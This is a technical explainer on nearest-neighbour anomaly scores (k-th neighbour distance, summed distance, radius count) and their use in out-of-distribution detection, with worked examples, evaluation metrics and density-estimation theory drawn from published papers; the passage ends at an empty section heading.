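# Nearest-neighbour distances as anomaly scores: k-th neighbour, summed distances and radius counts

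## What is an anomaly score, and what does it need from a set of known examples?

Anomaly detection is the search for data that do not fit an expected pattern. Banks use it to spot stolen cards, and engineers use it to spot faults in spacecraft. *Anomaly Detection*, a survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), traces statistical work on the problem back to the nineteenth century.

Many methods first give each input an anomaly score, a number that is higher the stranger the input looks, and decide later whether the input is an anomaly. Nearest-neighbour methods compute this score by comparing the input with a stored collection of examples. An input close to several of them gets a low score, and one with nothing nearby gets a high score. The score is commonly based on the distance to the k-th closest example, the sum of the distances to the k closest, or the number of examples within a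 fixed radius. All three are calculated from the distances between the input and the stored examples.

### Inputs as lists of numbers

Measuring the distance between two inputs requires describing each one as a list of d numbers, called its feature vector. For a card payment, the numbers can be plain attributes, such as the amount spent and the hours since the previous payment. For a photograph, they are usually several hundred internal activation values that a neural network computes from the image.

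Once two inputs are lists of the same length, the usual way to compare them is Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance of school geometry carried over to d coordinates. For feature vectors x and y it is

‖x − y‖ = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x_d − y_d)²).

If one payment is $40, made 20 hours after the previous one, and another is $43, made 24 hours after the one before it, the differences are 3 and 4, so the Euclidean distance between them is √(9 + 16) = 5. This distance depends on the units. If the gap is recorded in minutes, the second difference becomes 240 and the distance just over 240, so the amount spent barely affects it. Other measures can be used instead of Euclidean distance. For categorical attributes, such as the type of shop, Chandola and colleagues mention a simple matching coefficient, which is based on how many attributes agree.

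The reference set is the n stored feature vectors, all examples of normal data, that the method compares an input against. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied the k-th neighbour distance to image classifiers, using each network's own training data as the reference set. For one network, that was 50,000 small photographs, each reduced to 512 numbers. Methods of this kind fit no formula to the normal data, so the stored examples are their only description of what is normal. If the set lacks a kind of normal input, that input will look anomalous, and any kind of anomaly included by mistake will look normal.

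### From a score to an alarm

An anomaly score by itself only ranks inputs. An analyst can work down the ranked list until the cases stop being interesting. An automatic system also needs a threshold beyond which it flags an input, and the score and threshold together make a detector.

Sun and colleagues set the threshold using only normal data, so that a high share of normal inputs, typically 95%, passes. This is convenient because anomalies are often hard to collect. In air traffic safety, for example, an anomaly may be a catastrophe. The rule also fixes the false alarm rate in advance, at 5% of normal inputs in the typical case. Even that rate can be a serious problem when anomalies are rare. If one input in a thousand is anomalous, the detector raises about 50 false alarms for each anomaly in the data. Chandola and colleagues describe the same problem in intrusion detection, where a false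 alarm rate of a few percent over millions of records can overwhelm the analyst.

Papers on neural networks often flip the sign of the score, so that a high value means "normal". Sun and colleagues, for example, compare the negative of the neighbour distance with their threshold. Flipping the sign only reverses the order of the inputs.

### One dataset, or new inputs against a clean one

People use the same anomaly scores for two different tasks, and the names for these tasks are inconsistent. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the user guide for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, calls them outlier detection and novelty detection.

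Outlier detection starts with a single dataset in which some entries may be bad, and nobody knows which. A typical use is cleaning a collection of images before training a network on it. With no clean reference set, the method compares each point with all the others in the dataset, leaving out the point itself, which would otherwise be its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. "Normal" then means whatever the majority looks like. Novelty detection scores new inputs, as they arrive, against a reference set that somebody has reason to regard as normal. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) sorts five overlapping research areas by this and other criteria, and finds that only outlier detection methods are given all the observations at once, while methods in the other four areas train first and test later.

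A clean reference set matters most when anomalies resemble one another. Suppose a gang makes a hundred nearly identical fraudulent payments. Within a single dataset, these payments are one another's nearest neighbours, so they all score low. Against a reference set that contains no such payments, all hundred can score high. The scikit-learn guide makes the same distinction: in outlier detection the anomalies must not form a dense cluster, while in novelty detection they may, as long as the cluster lies where reference examples are sparse. For this reason, Chandola and colleagues expect fewer missed anomalies when the reference data are known to be normal.

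Reference sets are rarely free of anomalies. A common compromise is to treat a sample of unlabelled data as normal, which works only if the sample contains very few anomalies and those few do not change the scores much.

### Why a classifier needs the check

Much of the recent work on scoring new inputs concerns neural network classifiers. In this work, an input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same source as the reference set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. A different source can mean a new kind of object, such as an airplane shown to a network trained only on cats and dogs, or a familiar object in an unfamiliar form, such as a cartoon of a cat. Yang and colleagues report that most work in the area aims to detect new kinds of object, because people generally want a classifier to recognize the cartoon as a cat.

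A classifier assigns every input to one of the classes it was trained on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier trained on cats and dogs will label an airplane as one or the other, and may do so confidently if the airplane has a feature that distinguishes the two animals. In a neural network classifier, the last step, called the softmax, turns the raw outputs into probabilities that add up to 1 over the known classes, which leaves no probability for "neither". In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and on average it gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%.

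The probability is still useful, although that figure is alarming if read as a degree of confidence. In about 90% of pairs of one real digit and one noise image, the real digit had the higher probability. The classifier's own output is therefore a crude anomaly score, and it provides a baseline for judging neighbour distances.

An outlier is also not necessarily an OOD input. Li and colleagues stress that an outlier may come from a sparse part of the normal distribution, with no change of source. For example, a customer who buys one wedding ring in twenty years makes an unusual payment, but its source is ordinary. A distance score measures only how far the payment lies from the others, so someone else has to check whether it is fraudulent.

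### AUROC and FPR95

The standard way to grade an anomaly score is to compare pairs of inputs, as in the digit experiment. The resulting measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen normal input, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones at every possible threshold, so AUROC measures how well the score orders inputs, without depending on any one threshold.

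FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when the threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which can mislead because the "positives" in this literature are the normal inputs, so a false positive is an anomaly that the detector accepts as normal. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, its value is the same whichever group is called positive.

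Ten invented scores are enough to compute both. Six normal inputs have distances of 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.4 from their neighbours, and four anomalies have distances of 1.5, 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7.

| Anomaly's score | Normal inputs with a lower score | At threshold 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 of 6 | accepted |
| 2.1 | 5 of 6 | accepted |
| 3.0 | 6 of 6 | flagged |
| 3.7 | 6 of 6 | flagged |

There are 4 × 6 = 24 pairs of one anomaly and one normal input, and the anomaly has the higher score in 4 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 21 of them. AUROC is 21/24, or 87.5%. For FPR95 the threshold has to let at least 95% of the normal inputs through. Five out of six is only 83%, so all six must pass, and the lowest threshold that allows this is 2.4. Two of the four anomalies score no more than 2.4, which makes FPR95 50%. (With so few inputs the 95% is a formality. Real tests use thousands.)

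The two measures can respond very differently to the same change. Suppose the highest-scoring normal input had scored 1.7 instead of 2.4. AUROC would rise modestly, to 22/24 or about 92%. FPR95 would halve to 25%, because the threshold could drop to 1.7 and only the anomaly at 1.5 would be accepted as normal. A few odd normal inputs can therefore make FPR95 much worse while AUROC stays fairly high. Neither measure accounts for how rare anomalies are in use, so a detector with an excellent AUROC can still overwhelm its operator with false alarms. For that reason Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which changes with the proportion of anomalies in the test.

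### The assumption behind the distances

Every nearest-neighbour score assumes that anomalies lie farther from the normal examples than normal inputs do, but not that they lie at any particular distance. Distances are measured between feature vectors, so an anomaly that looks nothing like a normal example to a person can still have nearly the same feature vector.

Anomalies sometimes clearly do lie far from the known examples. Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, so that images of the same class ended up close together. They then showed it photographs of house numbers. The distance to the k-th neighbour separated the house numbers from the animals and vehicles with an AUROC of 99.5%, and a threshold that accepted 95% of the normal photographs accepted only 2.4% of the house numbers.

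An anomaly score can fail when a network's features don't separate anomalies from the known examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and the dogs' feature vectors largely overlapped with the cats'. AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than chance. The score was the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average of each class after allowing for the spread of the data, so the figure is not a result for nearest neighbours. But the same overlap affects nearest-neighbour distances, because where dogs and cats share a region of feature space, the nearest stored cat is as close to a dog as it is to another cat.

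Li and colleagues conclude from cases like this that detecting OOD inputs with a supervised classifier's features is misconceived. The house numbers suggest a narrower conclusion, that success depends on which anomalies turn up. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also reports that distance methods easily detect inputs from a visibly different domain, while new classes from the same domain as the training data tend to lie close to it and go undetected.

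This failure can also occur without neural networks. Chandola and colleagues imagine a shopper whose weekly bill is $100, except at Christmas, when it reaches $1,000. A bill of $1,000 in July is suspicious, but if the feature vector holds only the amount, the July bill is identical to the Christmas bills and any neighbour score must treat them alike. Adding the date as a second feature separates them. A thief who knows the shopper's habits can still make the fraud look normal by spending $100 a week, and Chandola and colleagues list this sort of imitation among the field's standing difficulties.

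The assumption also requires normal inputs to lie close to the reference set. A shopper who moves to a more expensive city will trigger alarms every week until somebody adds the new bills to the stored ones. The reference set can also contain unhelpful examples from the start. Liu and colleagues separated the stored features near the centre of the training data from the extreme ones, and measured the distances from each group to test inputs along one feature coordinate. The central features were closer to normal inputs than to OOD inputs, as the assumption requires, but the extreme ones were on average farther from normal inputs than from new classes of the same domain.

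## How do the k-th distance, the summed distance and the radius count work?

The radius count came first. By the 1990s statisticians had more than a hundred tests for outliers, but Knorr and Ng (1998), in *Algorithms for Mining Distance-Based Outliers in Large Datasets*, objected that almost all of them handled only one attribute at a time and that all of them assumed a particular distribution. An analyst who did not know an attribute's distribution had to try several until one fitted. Counting neighbours avoids both problems because it needs only a way to measure the distance between two records.

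### A limit on the number of neighbours

Knorr and Ng's definition uses a fraction p and a distance D. A point is a DB(p, D)-outlier (DB for "distance-based") if at least a fraction p of the dataset lies farther from it than D. This limits the radius count N_r(x), the number of examples at distance r or less from x, with r = D. In a dataset of 1,000 points with p = 0.998, at least 998 points must lie beyond D, so at most two may lie within it. One of those two is the point itself, so an outlier can have at most one other point within D.

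Knorr and Ng tried the rule on players in the National Hockey League.

| Season | Attributes | p | D | Outliers listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | points, plus-minus, penalty minutes | 0.998 | 29.6985 | Wayne Gretzky, Sergei Fedorov |
| 1996 | points, plus-minus, penalty minutes | 0.998 | 26.3044 | Vladimir Konstantinov |
| 1996 | games, goals, shooting percentage | 0.997 | 5 | Chris Osgood, Mario Lemieux |
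| 1996 | games and four special kinds of goal, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 0.996 | 0.447214 | Alexander Mogilny, Mario Lemieux |

Plus-minus is the number of even-strength goals a player's team scored while he was on the ice, minus the number it conceded. The average player had fewer than 20 points and a plus-minus of 0. Gretzky had 130 points and a plus-minus of −25, and Fedorov had 120 points and +48. Both were far from most other players and from each other. The Euclidean distance between them is 75, more than twice D, so neither counts as the other's neighbour.

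Osgood, a goalkeeper, took one shot in 50 games and scored, which gave him a shooting percentage of 100. He is an outlier, but probably not one that a coach would care about. Mogilny is the most interesting case because only the combination of his five figures was rare. None of them was the highest or lowest in the league, so checking each one separately would not have flagged him.

Knorr and Ng also claim that their definition covers some older tests. A common test for normally distributed data flags any value three or more standard deviations (σ) from the mean. According to their lemma, the DB rule with p = 0.9988 and D = 0.13σ flags exactly the same values.

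The share of a normal distribution within 0.13σ of a value is about 10.3% at the mean. It falls steadily with distance from the mean, to 1.4% at 2σ and 0.118% at 3σ. The rule flags a value when this share is 0.12% or less, so it flags values about 2.994σ or more from the mean. The lemma is therefore correct except for the rounding of p.

Any other D gives practically the same boundary if p is chosen to match, for example D = 0.5σ with p = 0.994. The lemma describes the whole distribution, however, and a sample is noisier. In a sample of 1,000 values, on average only 1.2 lie within 0.13σ of a value at 3σ, so whether the rule flags that value depends largely on chance.

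### Ranking by the k-th distance

In the hockey runs D goes from less than 0.5 to almost 30, depending on the attributes and their units. Knorr and Ng expected users to find it by trial and error, perhaps over many runs. Ramaswamy, Rastogi and Shim, in *Efficient Algorithms for Mining Outliers from Large Data Sets* (2000), objected to this. They also objected that the rule gives no ranking. A point with hardly any neighbours within D is in some sense a stronger outlier than a point with several, but the rule puts both on the same unordered list. (A third objection concerned the speed of one of Knorr and Ng's search algorithms.)

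Their alternative is to rank points by the k-th neighbour distance r_k(x), the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour. The method computes the distance from x to every other point, sorts the distances from smallest to largest, and takes the k-th. The points with the largest values are the outliers. The user chooses k and the number of outliers to report, but no longer has to choose D. The number of outliers is easier to choose than D because it is usually small, depends little on the dataset, and can be set to the number of cases an analyst has time to examine.

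The data now determine the distance that separates outliers from the rest. If the user asks for twenty outliers, that distance is the twentieth-largest value of r_k, which replaces D.

### Same decisions, different rankings

The k-th distance and the radius count are more closely related than this history suggests. For any input x, any radius r and any k,

r_k(x) > r exactly when N_r(x) < k.

This follows from sorting the distances from x to the reference examples. If the k-th distance is greater than r, so is every later one, which leaves at most k − 1 examples within r. If the k-th distance is r or less, so are the k − 1 before it, and at least k examples lie within r.

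A detector that flags inputs with r_k(x) above 2 therefore flags the same inputs as one that looks for fewer than k examples within radius 2. In Knorr and Ng's terms, a DB(p, D)-outlier in a dataset of n points is a point with r_k(x) > D, where k is n(1 − p) rounded down. With 1,000 players and p = 0.998, k is 2, so the rule flags every player whose second-nearest other player is farther than D.

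The agreement covers only which players are outliers, not how they rank. If the analyst keeps p fixed and slowly raises D, each player drops off the list of outliers when D reaches his k-th neighbour distance, so the players leave in order of r_k, smallest first. If the analyst keeps D fixed and raises p instead, the limit on neighbours tightens and the players leave in order of N_r, largest first. Knorr and Ng remark in a footnote that p and D give some indication of how strong an outlier is, and these two procedures make the remark precise.

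The second ranking uses the radius count as a graded score, with a lower count meaning a more anomalous input. Its weakness is that counts are whole numbers and cannot fall below zero. If one input lies three radii from its nearest reference example and another lies three hundred, they tie with a count of 0, although the second is far more remote by k-th distance. The count ranking, unlike the k-th distance ranking, also depends on the units. Switching from metres to centimetres multiplies every r_k by 100 and leaves the k-th distance ranking unchanged, but a radius of 2 now means two centimetres, so most counts fall to zero unless the radius is changed too.

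Off-by-one errors are common because people disagree on whether a point is its own neighbour. Ramaswamy and colleagues restate the DB rule as "no more than k points within the distance", and note that the points it flags also rank highest by r_k. This is true only if the count includes the point itself; otherwise, the matching score is r_{k+1}.

Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng (2023), in *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers*, trace the problem to the difference between outlier detection, where the search must skip the point itself, and novelty detection, where it should skip nothing. Most definitions assume outlier detection but most software assumes novelty detection, and there is no clear guidance on converting one into the other.

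*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes a typical way to set the threshold for new inputs, which is to compute the k-th neighbour distance of every reference example within the reference set, sort these distances, and choose a value that only a small share of them exceed. If the search returns each reference example as its own nearest neighbour, the threshold is based on the distance to the (k − 1)-th real neighbour and is too low. The difference is small with k = 50, but with k = 1 every reference distance is zero, so the threshold is zero and the detector flags every new input that is not an exact copy of a stored one.

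### Adding up the distances

The k-th distance depends on a single neighbour. The other k − 1 can lie anywhere closer in without changing it. Angiulli and Pizzuti, in *Fast Outlier Detection in High Dimensional Spaces* (2002), made this their objection to Ramaswamy and colleagues' ranking. They drew two points with the same distance to the tenth neighbour but different surroundings, and argued that the two are not outliers to the same degree. Their score, which they call the weight of a point, is the summed distance

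S_k(x) = r_1(x) + r_2(x) + … + r_k(x).

Dividing it by k gives the mean distance to the k nearest neighbours, which ranks points identically.

Three invented points show the difference for k = 5.

| Point | Distances to the five nearest examples | r_5 | S_5 | Count within 2 | Count within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2.5, 3, 3, 3, 5 | 5 | 16.5 | 0 | 4 |

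The k-th distance is the same for all three points. The summed distance ranks B as the most anomalous, then C, then A. The radius count only partly separates them at either radius in the table. C has as few neighbours as B within a radius of 2, and as many as A within a radius of 3.

The rankings can also contradict each other. If A's fifth neighbour moves from distance 5 to 6, A has the largest r_5 and becomes the most anomalous of the three points by that score. It is still the least anomalous by the other two scores, because its sum, now 10, is the lowest and its count within 2 is the highest.

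Whether the sum or the k-th distance scores A better depends on what A's four close neighbours are. If they are normal examples, A should get a low score, and the sum is the better measure. But suppose that A and its neighbours are five near-identical fraudulent payments in an uncleaned dataset. Each of the five then has four close neighbours, all fraudulent, and only the fifth distance reaches the normal payments. The k-th distance gives A the same score as B, while the sum gives A a lower score because its fraudulent neighbours are close. Angiulli and Pizzuti's objection is therefore strongest when the reference set is clean, since a close neighbour is then good evidence that an input is normal.

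There is a limit to how far the two scores can diverge. None of the k distances is larger than r_k(x), and one of them is r_k(x) itself, so

r_k(x) ≤ S_k(x) ≤ k · r_k(x).

The sum reaches the upper bound when all k neighbours are equally far away, and the lower bound when k − 1 of them are exact copies of x. For A, B and C, the bounds are 5 and 25. So if one input's k-th distance is more than k times another's, its sum is also larger, and both scores rank it as more anomalous. This guarantee is useful for k = 5, but for k = 200, which Sun and colleagues used for one of their networks, it applies only when one k-th distance is more than 200 times the other.

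The sum is also related to the radius count. Imagine a circle that grows outwards from x. At radius r it contains N_r(x) examples, so k − N_r(x) of the k nearest are still outside, as long as that number is positive. A neighbour at distance 3 stays outside while the radius grows from 0 to 3, and so contributes 3. Adding up the contributions of all k neighbours gives

S_k(x) = ∫₀^∞ max(k − N_r(x), 0) dr.

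For C, five neighbours are outside the radius until it reaches 2.5, which contributes 12.5 to the sum. Four are outside from 2.5 to 3, and one is outside from 3 to 5, each contributing 2 in total over its interval. The sum is 16.5, as in the table. Because it combines the counts at every radius up to r_k(x), it does not depend on choosing a suitable radius. The count at a single radius separates A, B and C only if that radius is at least 2.5 and less than 3.

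Angiulli and Pizzuti save work by cutting this calculation short. Suppose a search has found every neighbour of C within radius 3, and their distances add up to 11.5. The one missing neighbour must be more than 3 away, so the full sum is more than 14.5. A similar upper bound lets the search drop a point once the point clearly cannot be among the top outliers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues use squared Euclidean distances to avoid taking square roots. Squaring preserves the order of distances, so it doesn't change the ranking by r_k, but it can change the ranking by the sum. With k = 2, a point with neighbours at distances 1 and 5 has a sum of 6, and a point with both neighbours at 3.5 has a sum of 7. With squared distances, the sums are 26 and 24.5, so the ranking reverses. Some search libraries return squared distances, which need to be converted back with a square root before they are summed.

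### Weighted sums

The k-th distance and the mean distance are both weighted averages of the same k numbers. The k-th distance gives all the weight to the farthest neighbour, and the mean gives every neighbour the same weight. Muhr and colleagues use this to define a whole family of scores,

score(x) = (w₁r₁(x) + … + w_k r_k(x)) / (w₁ + … + w_k).

They borrow several sets of weights from nearest-neighbour classification, in which the closest stored examples vote on an input's class and the nearest get the most say. For outlier detection they reverse the weights, so that the farthest neighbour counts most. Applied to A, B and C, their schemes give these scores:

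| Weights | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| farthest neighbour only (r_5) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| equal (the mean distance) | 1.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| by rank: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.33 | 4.80 | 3.63 |
| proportional to distance | 3.22 | 4.65 | 3.53 |
| exponential in distance | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.32 |
| linear: 0 for the nearest distance, 1 for the farthest | 5 | 5 | 4.25 |

Weighting by rank is a compromise between the mean and the k-th distance, and it ranks the points in the same order as the mean. The last two rows make C the least anomalous of the three points, which is odd because each of C's five distances is at least as large as the corresponding distance for A.

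This happens because these weights depend on the distances themselves. A's four close neighbours get almost no weight, or none at all, so A's score is close to 5. C's middle neighbours are farther away, so they get some weight and pull the average down towards 3. Moving a neighbour farther from an input can therefore lower the input's anomaly score. This cannot happen with weights fixed in advance, such as equal weights or weights by rank, because increasing any of the sorted distances then either raises the score or leaves it unchanged. The linear scheme's formula also divides zero by zero if all k neighbours are equally far away.

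### What papers mean by "KNN"

"KNN", short for "k nearest neighbours", most often refers to the classification method, but in anomaly detection it refers to at least two different scores. When Sun and colleagues brought neighbour distances to image classifiers, they used "KNN" for the k-th distance, as their formula shows. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* uses the term the same way. Muhr and colleagues instead write "kthNN" for the k-th distance and "kNN" for the mean distance.

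Some papers cite one score and describe the other. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to improve existing OOD scores and uses Sun and colleagues' method as one of its baselines. Its supplement describes that method as computing all the distances, finding the k smallest and averaging them, which gives the mean distance instead of the k-th distance. *DAVIS* (2026), by the same four researchers, gives the same formula, so the two papers are not independent examples of the mix-up. Both descriptions also omit Sun and colleagues' step of scaling every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances.

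Neither the printed formula nor the results show which score the experiments used. On CIFAR-10, with the same type of network, Sun and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 29.15% for their method and Hassan and colleagues report 31.02%, but the two averages cover different collections of OOD images. Sun and colleagues had also tried the mean distance, choosing k separately for each version, and found it performed about as well as the k-th distance.

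The two scores are not interchangeable on individual inputs, even when their averages are similar. The mean is never larger than the k-th distance, so a threshold chosen for one is wrong for the other. With a threshold of 4.5, the k-th distance flags A, B and C, while the mean flags only B. Anyone who reuses a published k or threshold has to check in the code which distance it was chosen for.

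## What do neighbour distances say about how likely an input is?

Inputs should be more common where the reference examples lie closer together. Statisticians measure how common inputs are with probability density, the share of a distribution that falls in a small region divided by the region's volume. All three neighbour scores can be turned into estimates of density, but an input with low density isn't always an anomaly.

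### From a distance to a density

Draw a ball around the input x with radius r_k(x). It holds k of the n reference examples, which is a share of k/n. Its volume is c_d r_k(x)^d, where c_d is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions (π in two dimensions, where the ball is a circle and its volume an area). If the density f barely changes inside the ball, the share is roughly the density times the volume, so

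f(x) ≈ k / (n c_d r_k(x)^d).

With n = 1,000, d = 2 and k = 10, an input with r_k = 0.1 has an estimated density of 0.01 / (π × 0.01) = 0.318, and one with r_k = 0.3 has 0.01 / (π × 0.09) = 0.035. Tripling the distance divides the density by nine, because area grows with the square of the radius. In d dimensions it divides the density by 3^d, so in high dimensions even a very large difference in density produces only a small difference in distance.

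The radius count uses the same formula with the radius fixed and the count varying, f(x) ≈ N_r(x) / (n c_d r^d). A circle of radius 0.2 would hold about 40 examples at the first density and four or five at the second. If the circle holds no examples, the estimate is zero.

Where the density is constant in two dimensions, the mean distance to the ten nearest examples is on average 70% of the distance to the tenth. After correcting for this factor, the mean also gives a density estimate. *Bagged Regularized k-Distances for Anomaly Detection* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for any weighted sum of neighbour distances.

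They also note that a detector doesn't need to compute the density. Since k, n and c_d are the same for every input, ranking inputs from largest r_k to smallest also ranks them from lowest estimated density to highest. The estimate is not a proper density anyway, because it falls only as fast as 1/r^d far from the data and therefore integrates to infinity over all of space instead of 1.

### Why k can be too small or too large

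The estimate is noisy when k is small. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the true share inside the ball typically differs from k/n by about 1/√k of that value, which is 32% for k = 10 and 10% for k = 100.

A large k reduces this noise but needs a bigger ball. At a density of 0.318, going from k = 10 to k = 100 increases the circle's radius in the example from 0.1 to 0.32. The estimate then averages over places where the density may differ, which biases it. The bias is worst at the edge of the data. For an input on a straight edge, half the ball is empty, so the estimate is about half what it should be. A normal input there therefore seems more anomalous than it is.

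If the density changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, the bias is at most proportional to the ball's radius. The radius grows as (k/n)^(1/d), while the noise shrinks as 1/√k. The bias and noise are of similar size when k grows in proportion to n^(2/(d+2)), and the error then shrinks as n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving the error therefore takes 2^(d+2) times as much data, which is 16 times as much in two dimensions and 4,096 times in ten.

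This calculation leaves out constants that depend on the unknown density, so it doesn't determine which k to use in practice. The choice can matter a lot. When Cai and colleagues drew 1,000 points from a mixture of two normal distributions and estimated the density with values of k from 3 to 500, only a narrow range of k came close to the lowest error.

### When a distance threshold is the best decision

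A detector needs both the density of normal data near an input and the frequency of OOD inputs there. Theorem 6.1 of Sun and colleagues links a threshold on r_k to the best possible decision under one assumption about where OOD inputs fall.

Let a share ε of the incoming inputs be OOD, and let p_in and p_out be the densities of normal and OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is normal is

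P(normal | x) = (1 − ε) p_in(x) / ((1 − ε) p_in(x) + ε p_out(x)).

The Bayes-optimal rule accepts x if this probability is at least some level β. With β = 0.5, it makes the fewest mistakes overall. Sun and colleagues use the neighbour density estimate for p_in. They scale feature vectors to length 1, which puts them on the surface of a sphere, so the exponent in the estimate is one less than the number of coordinates. For p_out, they assume that OOD inputs never appear where normal data are dense and are spread evenly everywhere else, so p_out is zero where p_in is above a cut-off and a constant c₀ where it is below.

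In the dense region the probability of being normal is then 1, and the rule accepts everything. Outside it, the probability rises with p_in and reaches β when

p_in(x) = βεc₀ / ((1 − β)(1 − ε)).

Sun and colleagues set their estimated cut-off at exactly this value, so the rule rejects every input in the sparse region. It applies a single density threshold, which is equivalent to a threshold on r_k.

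In the two-dimensional example, with ε = 0.1, β = 0.5 and c₀ = 0.9, the density threshold is 0.1. This corresponds to r_k = 0.18, so the detector accepts the input with r_k = 0.1 and flags the one with r_k = 0.3. If half of all inputs were OOD (ε = 0.5), the threshold would fall to r_k = 0.06 and the detector would flag both. In practice ε and c₀ are unknown, so the theorem gives a reason to put a threshold on r_k but no usable value for it. Sun and colleagues therefore set the threshold from normal data.

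Thresholding r_k to detect OOD inputs relies on the assumption that they are evenly spread. Without it, the decision depends on the ratio of p_in to p_out, and r_k carries information only about p_in. Take two inputs that both have r_k = 0.1, and keep ε at 0.1. If p_out is 0.9 at the first and 9 at the second, the first is normal with probability 76% and the second with probability 24%. The best rule accepts the first and rejects the second, which no threshold on r_k can do because r_k is the same for both.

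Real OOD inputs are often uneven in this way. For instance, the dogs that overlapped with cats in Li and colleagues' experiment fell in the region where the theorem allows no OOD inputs. Sun and colleagues describe their method as free of distributional assumptions, which is true of the normal data, but the theorem makes a strong assumption about everything else. Some assumption is probably unavoidable. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites impossibility theorems according to which no method can learn to detect OOD inputs reliably in general if nothing is known about the distributions.

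The theorem also equates two estimates, so the decision is only as good as the density estimate it uses. Sun and colleagues quote an error bound for that estimate with the same two terms as before, (k/n)^(1/(m−1)) for bias and 1/√k for noise, where m is the number of coordinates. On CIFAR-10 they had n = 50,000, m = 512 and k = 50, which makes the first term 0.987. Lowering k to 1 only reduces it to 0.979. The bound is therefore almost uninformative for their network, unless its features vary in far fewer than 511 directions.

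### Anomalies inside the reference set

*Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, by Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), makes almost no assumption about how anomalies are spread. It assumes instead that they keep some distance from normal data. It also deals with the harder case of a single uncleaned dataset, using a contamination model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in the 1960s. Each data point comes from the distribution

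P = (1 − ε)P₀ + εP₁,

where P₀ produces normal points, P₁ produces anomalies and ε is the share of anomalies. Nobody knows any of the three. Here ε describes the stored data, whereas in Sun and colleagues' theorem it describes the inputs that arrive later.

The score Gu and colleagues study is the distance-to-a-measure, which researchers in geometry developed to recover shapes from noisy points. For a share p between 0 and 1, let r_p(x) be the radius of the smallest ball around x that holds at least a share p of the distribution. The distance-to-a-measure averages this radius over all shares up to a limit m (here a share of the data, and no longer a number of coordinates):

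d(x) = ((1/m) ∫₀^m r_p(x)^q dp)^(1/q).

Computed from n data points with k = mn, it becomes

d(x) = ((r_1(x)^q + … + r_k(x)^q) / k)^(1/q).

With q = 1 this is the mean distance, and as q grows without limit it approaches the k-th distance, so one analysis covers both common scores. Values in between give the farther neighbours more influence than the mean does. For point A from the earlier table, whose mean distance is 1.8 and whose k-th distance is 5, q = 2 gives 2.4.

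It needs three assumptions.

- The region that normal points come from is bounded, and it doesn't overlap the region that anomalies come from.
- A slightly larger share never requires a much larger ball. This fails for a tight cluster of exactly k points with empty space around it, because the ball has to cross the gap to reach one more point.
- A ball of radius r around a normal point x holds at least a share a(x)r^b of the normal distribution, where b acts as the intrinsic dimension of the data. This rules out thin spikes, where neighbours would be scarce even for normal points.

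Under the second assumption, Gu and colleagues bound the gap between the radius measured from n points and the true radius. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error at every possible x is at most C(β_n² + β_n√p), where

β_n = √((4/n)((d + 1) log 2n + log(8/δ)))

and C is a constant that converts an error in the ball's share into an error in its radius. For the data points themselves, as opposed to new inputs, they prove a similar bound in which the dimension d does not appear.

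The bounds are easy to evaluate if we leave C aside. For a million points in two dimensions, with k = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the ball is meant to hold 1% of the distribution and the error is at most 0.16 percentage points, which is a useful guarantee. For 50,000 points with 512 coordinates and k = 50, the ball is meant to hold 0.1%, but the bound for new inputs allows an error of 49 percentage points. The bound for the data points allows about 0.4 percentage points, which is still about four times the share being measured.

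Knowing the true radius helps only if it differs between normal points and anomalies. Gu and colleagues therefore prove that, if normal data thin out towards the edge of their region, every normal point in a "safety zone" inside the region scores lower than every anomaly. Any mistakes happen near the edge. For the k-th distance, a normal point is safe if a ball around it holds k points and has a radius smaller than η, the smallest distance between the normal region and the anomalous one.

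The result requires m > ε, meaning k must exceed the number of anomalies in the data. Otherwise, identical frauds could be one another's k nearest neighbours and all score zero. With 100 such frauds and k = 200, a fraud's k-th distance is at least η, but its mean distance is only guaranteed to reach η/2, because half the distances can be zero.

The weak point is the assumed gap between the two regions, which can rarely be checked in real data. Gu and colleagues illustrate their result with a cluster of five anomalies that moves towards a cloud of normally distributed points. As the cluster gets closer, the score misclassifies more of the cloud's outer points. The example also breaks the first assumption, because a normal distribution has no edge.

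### Averaging over subsets

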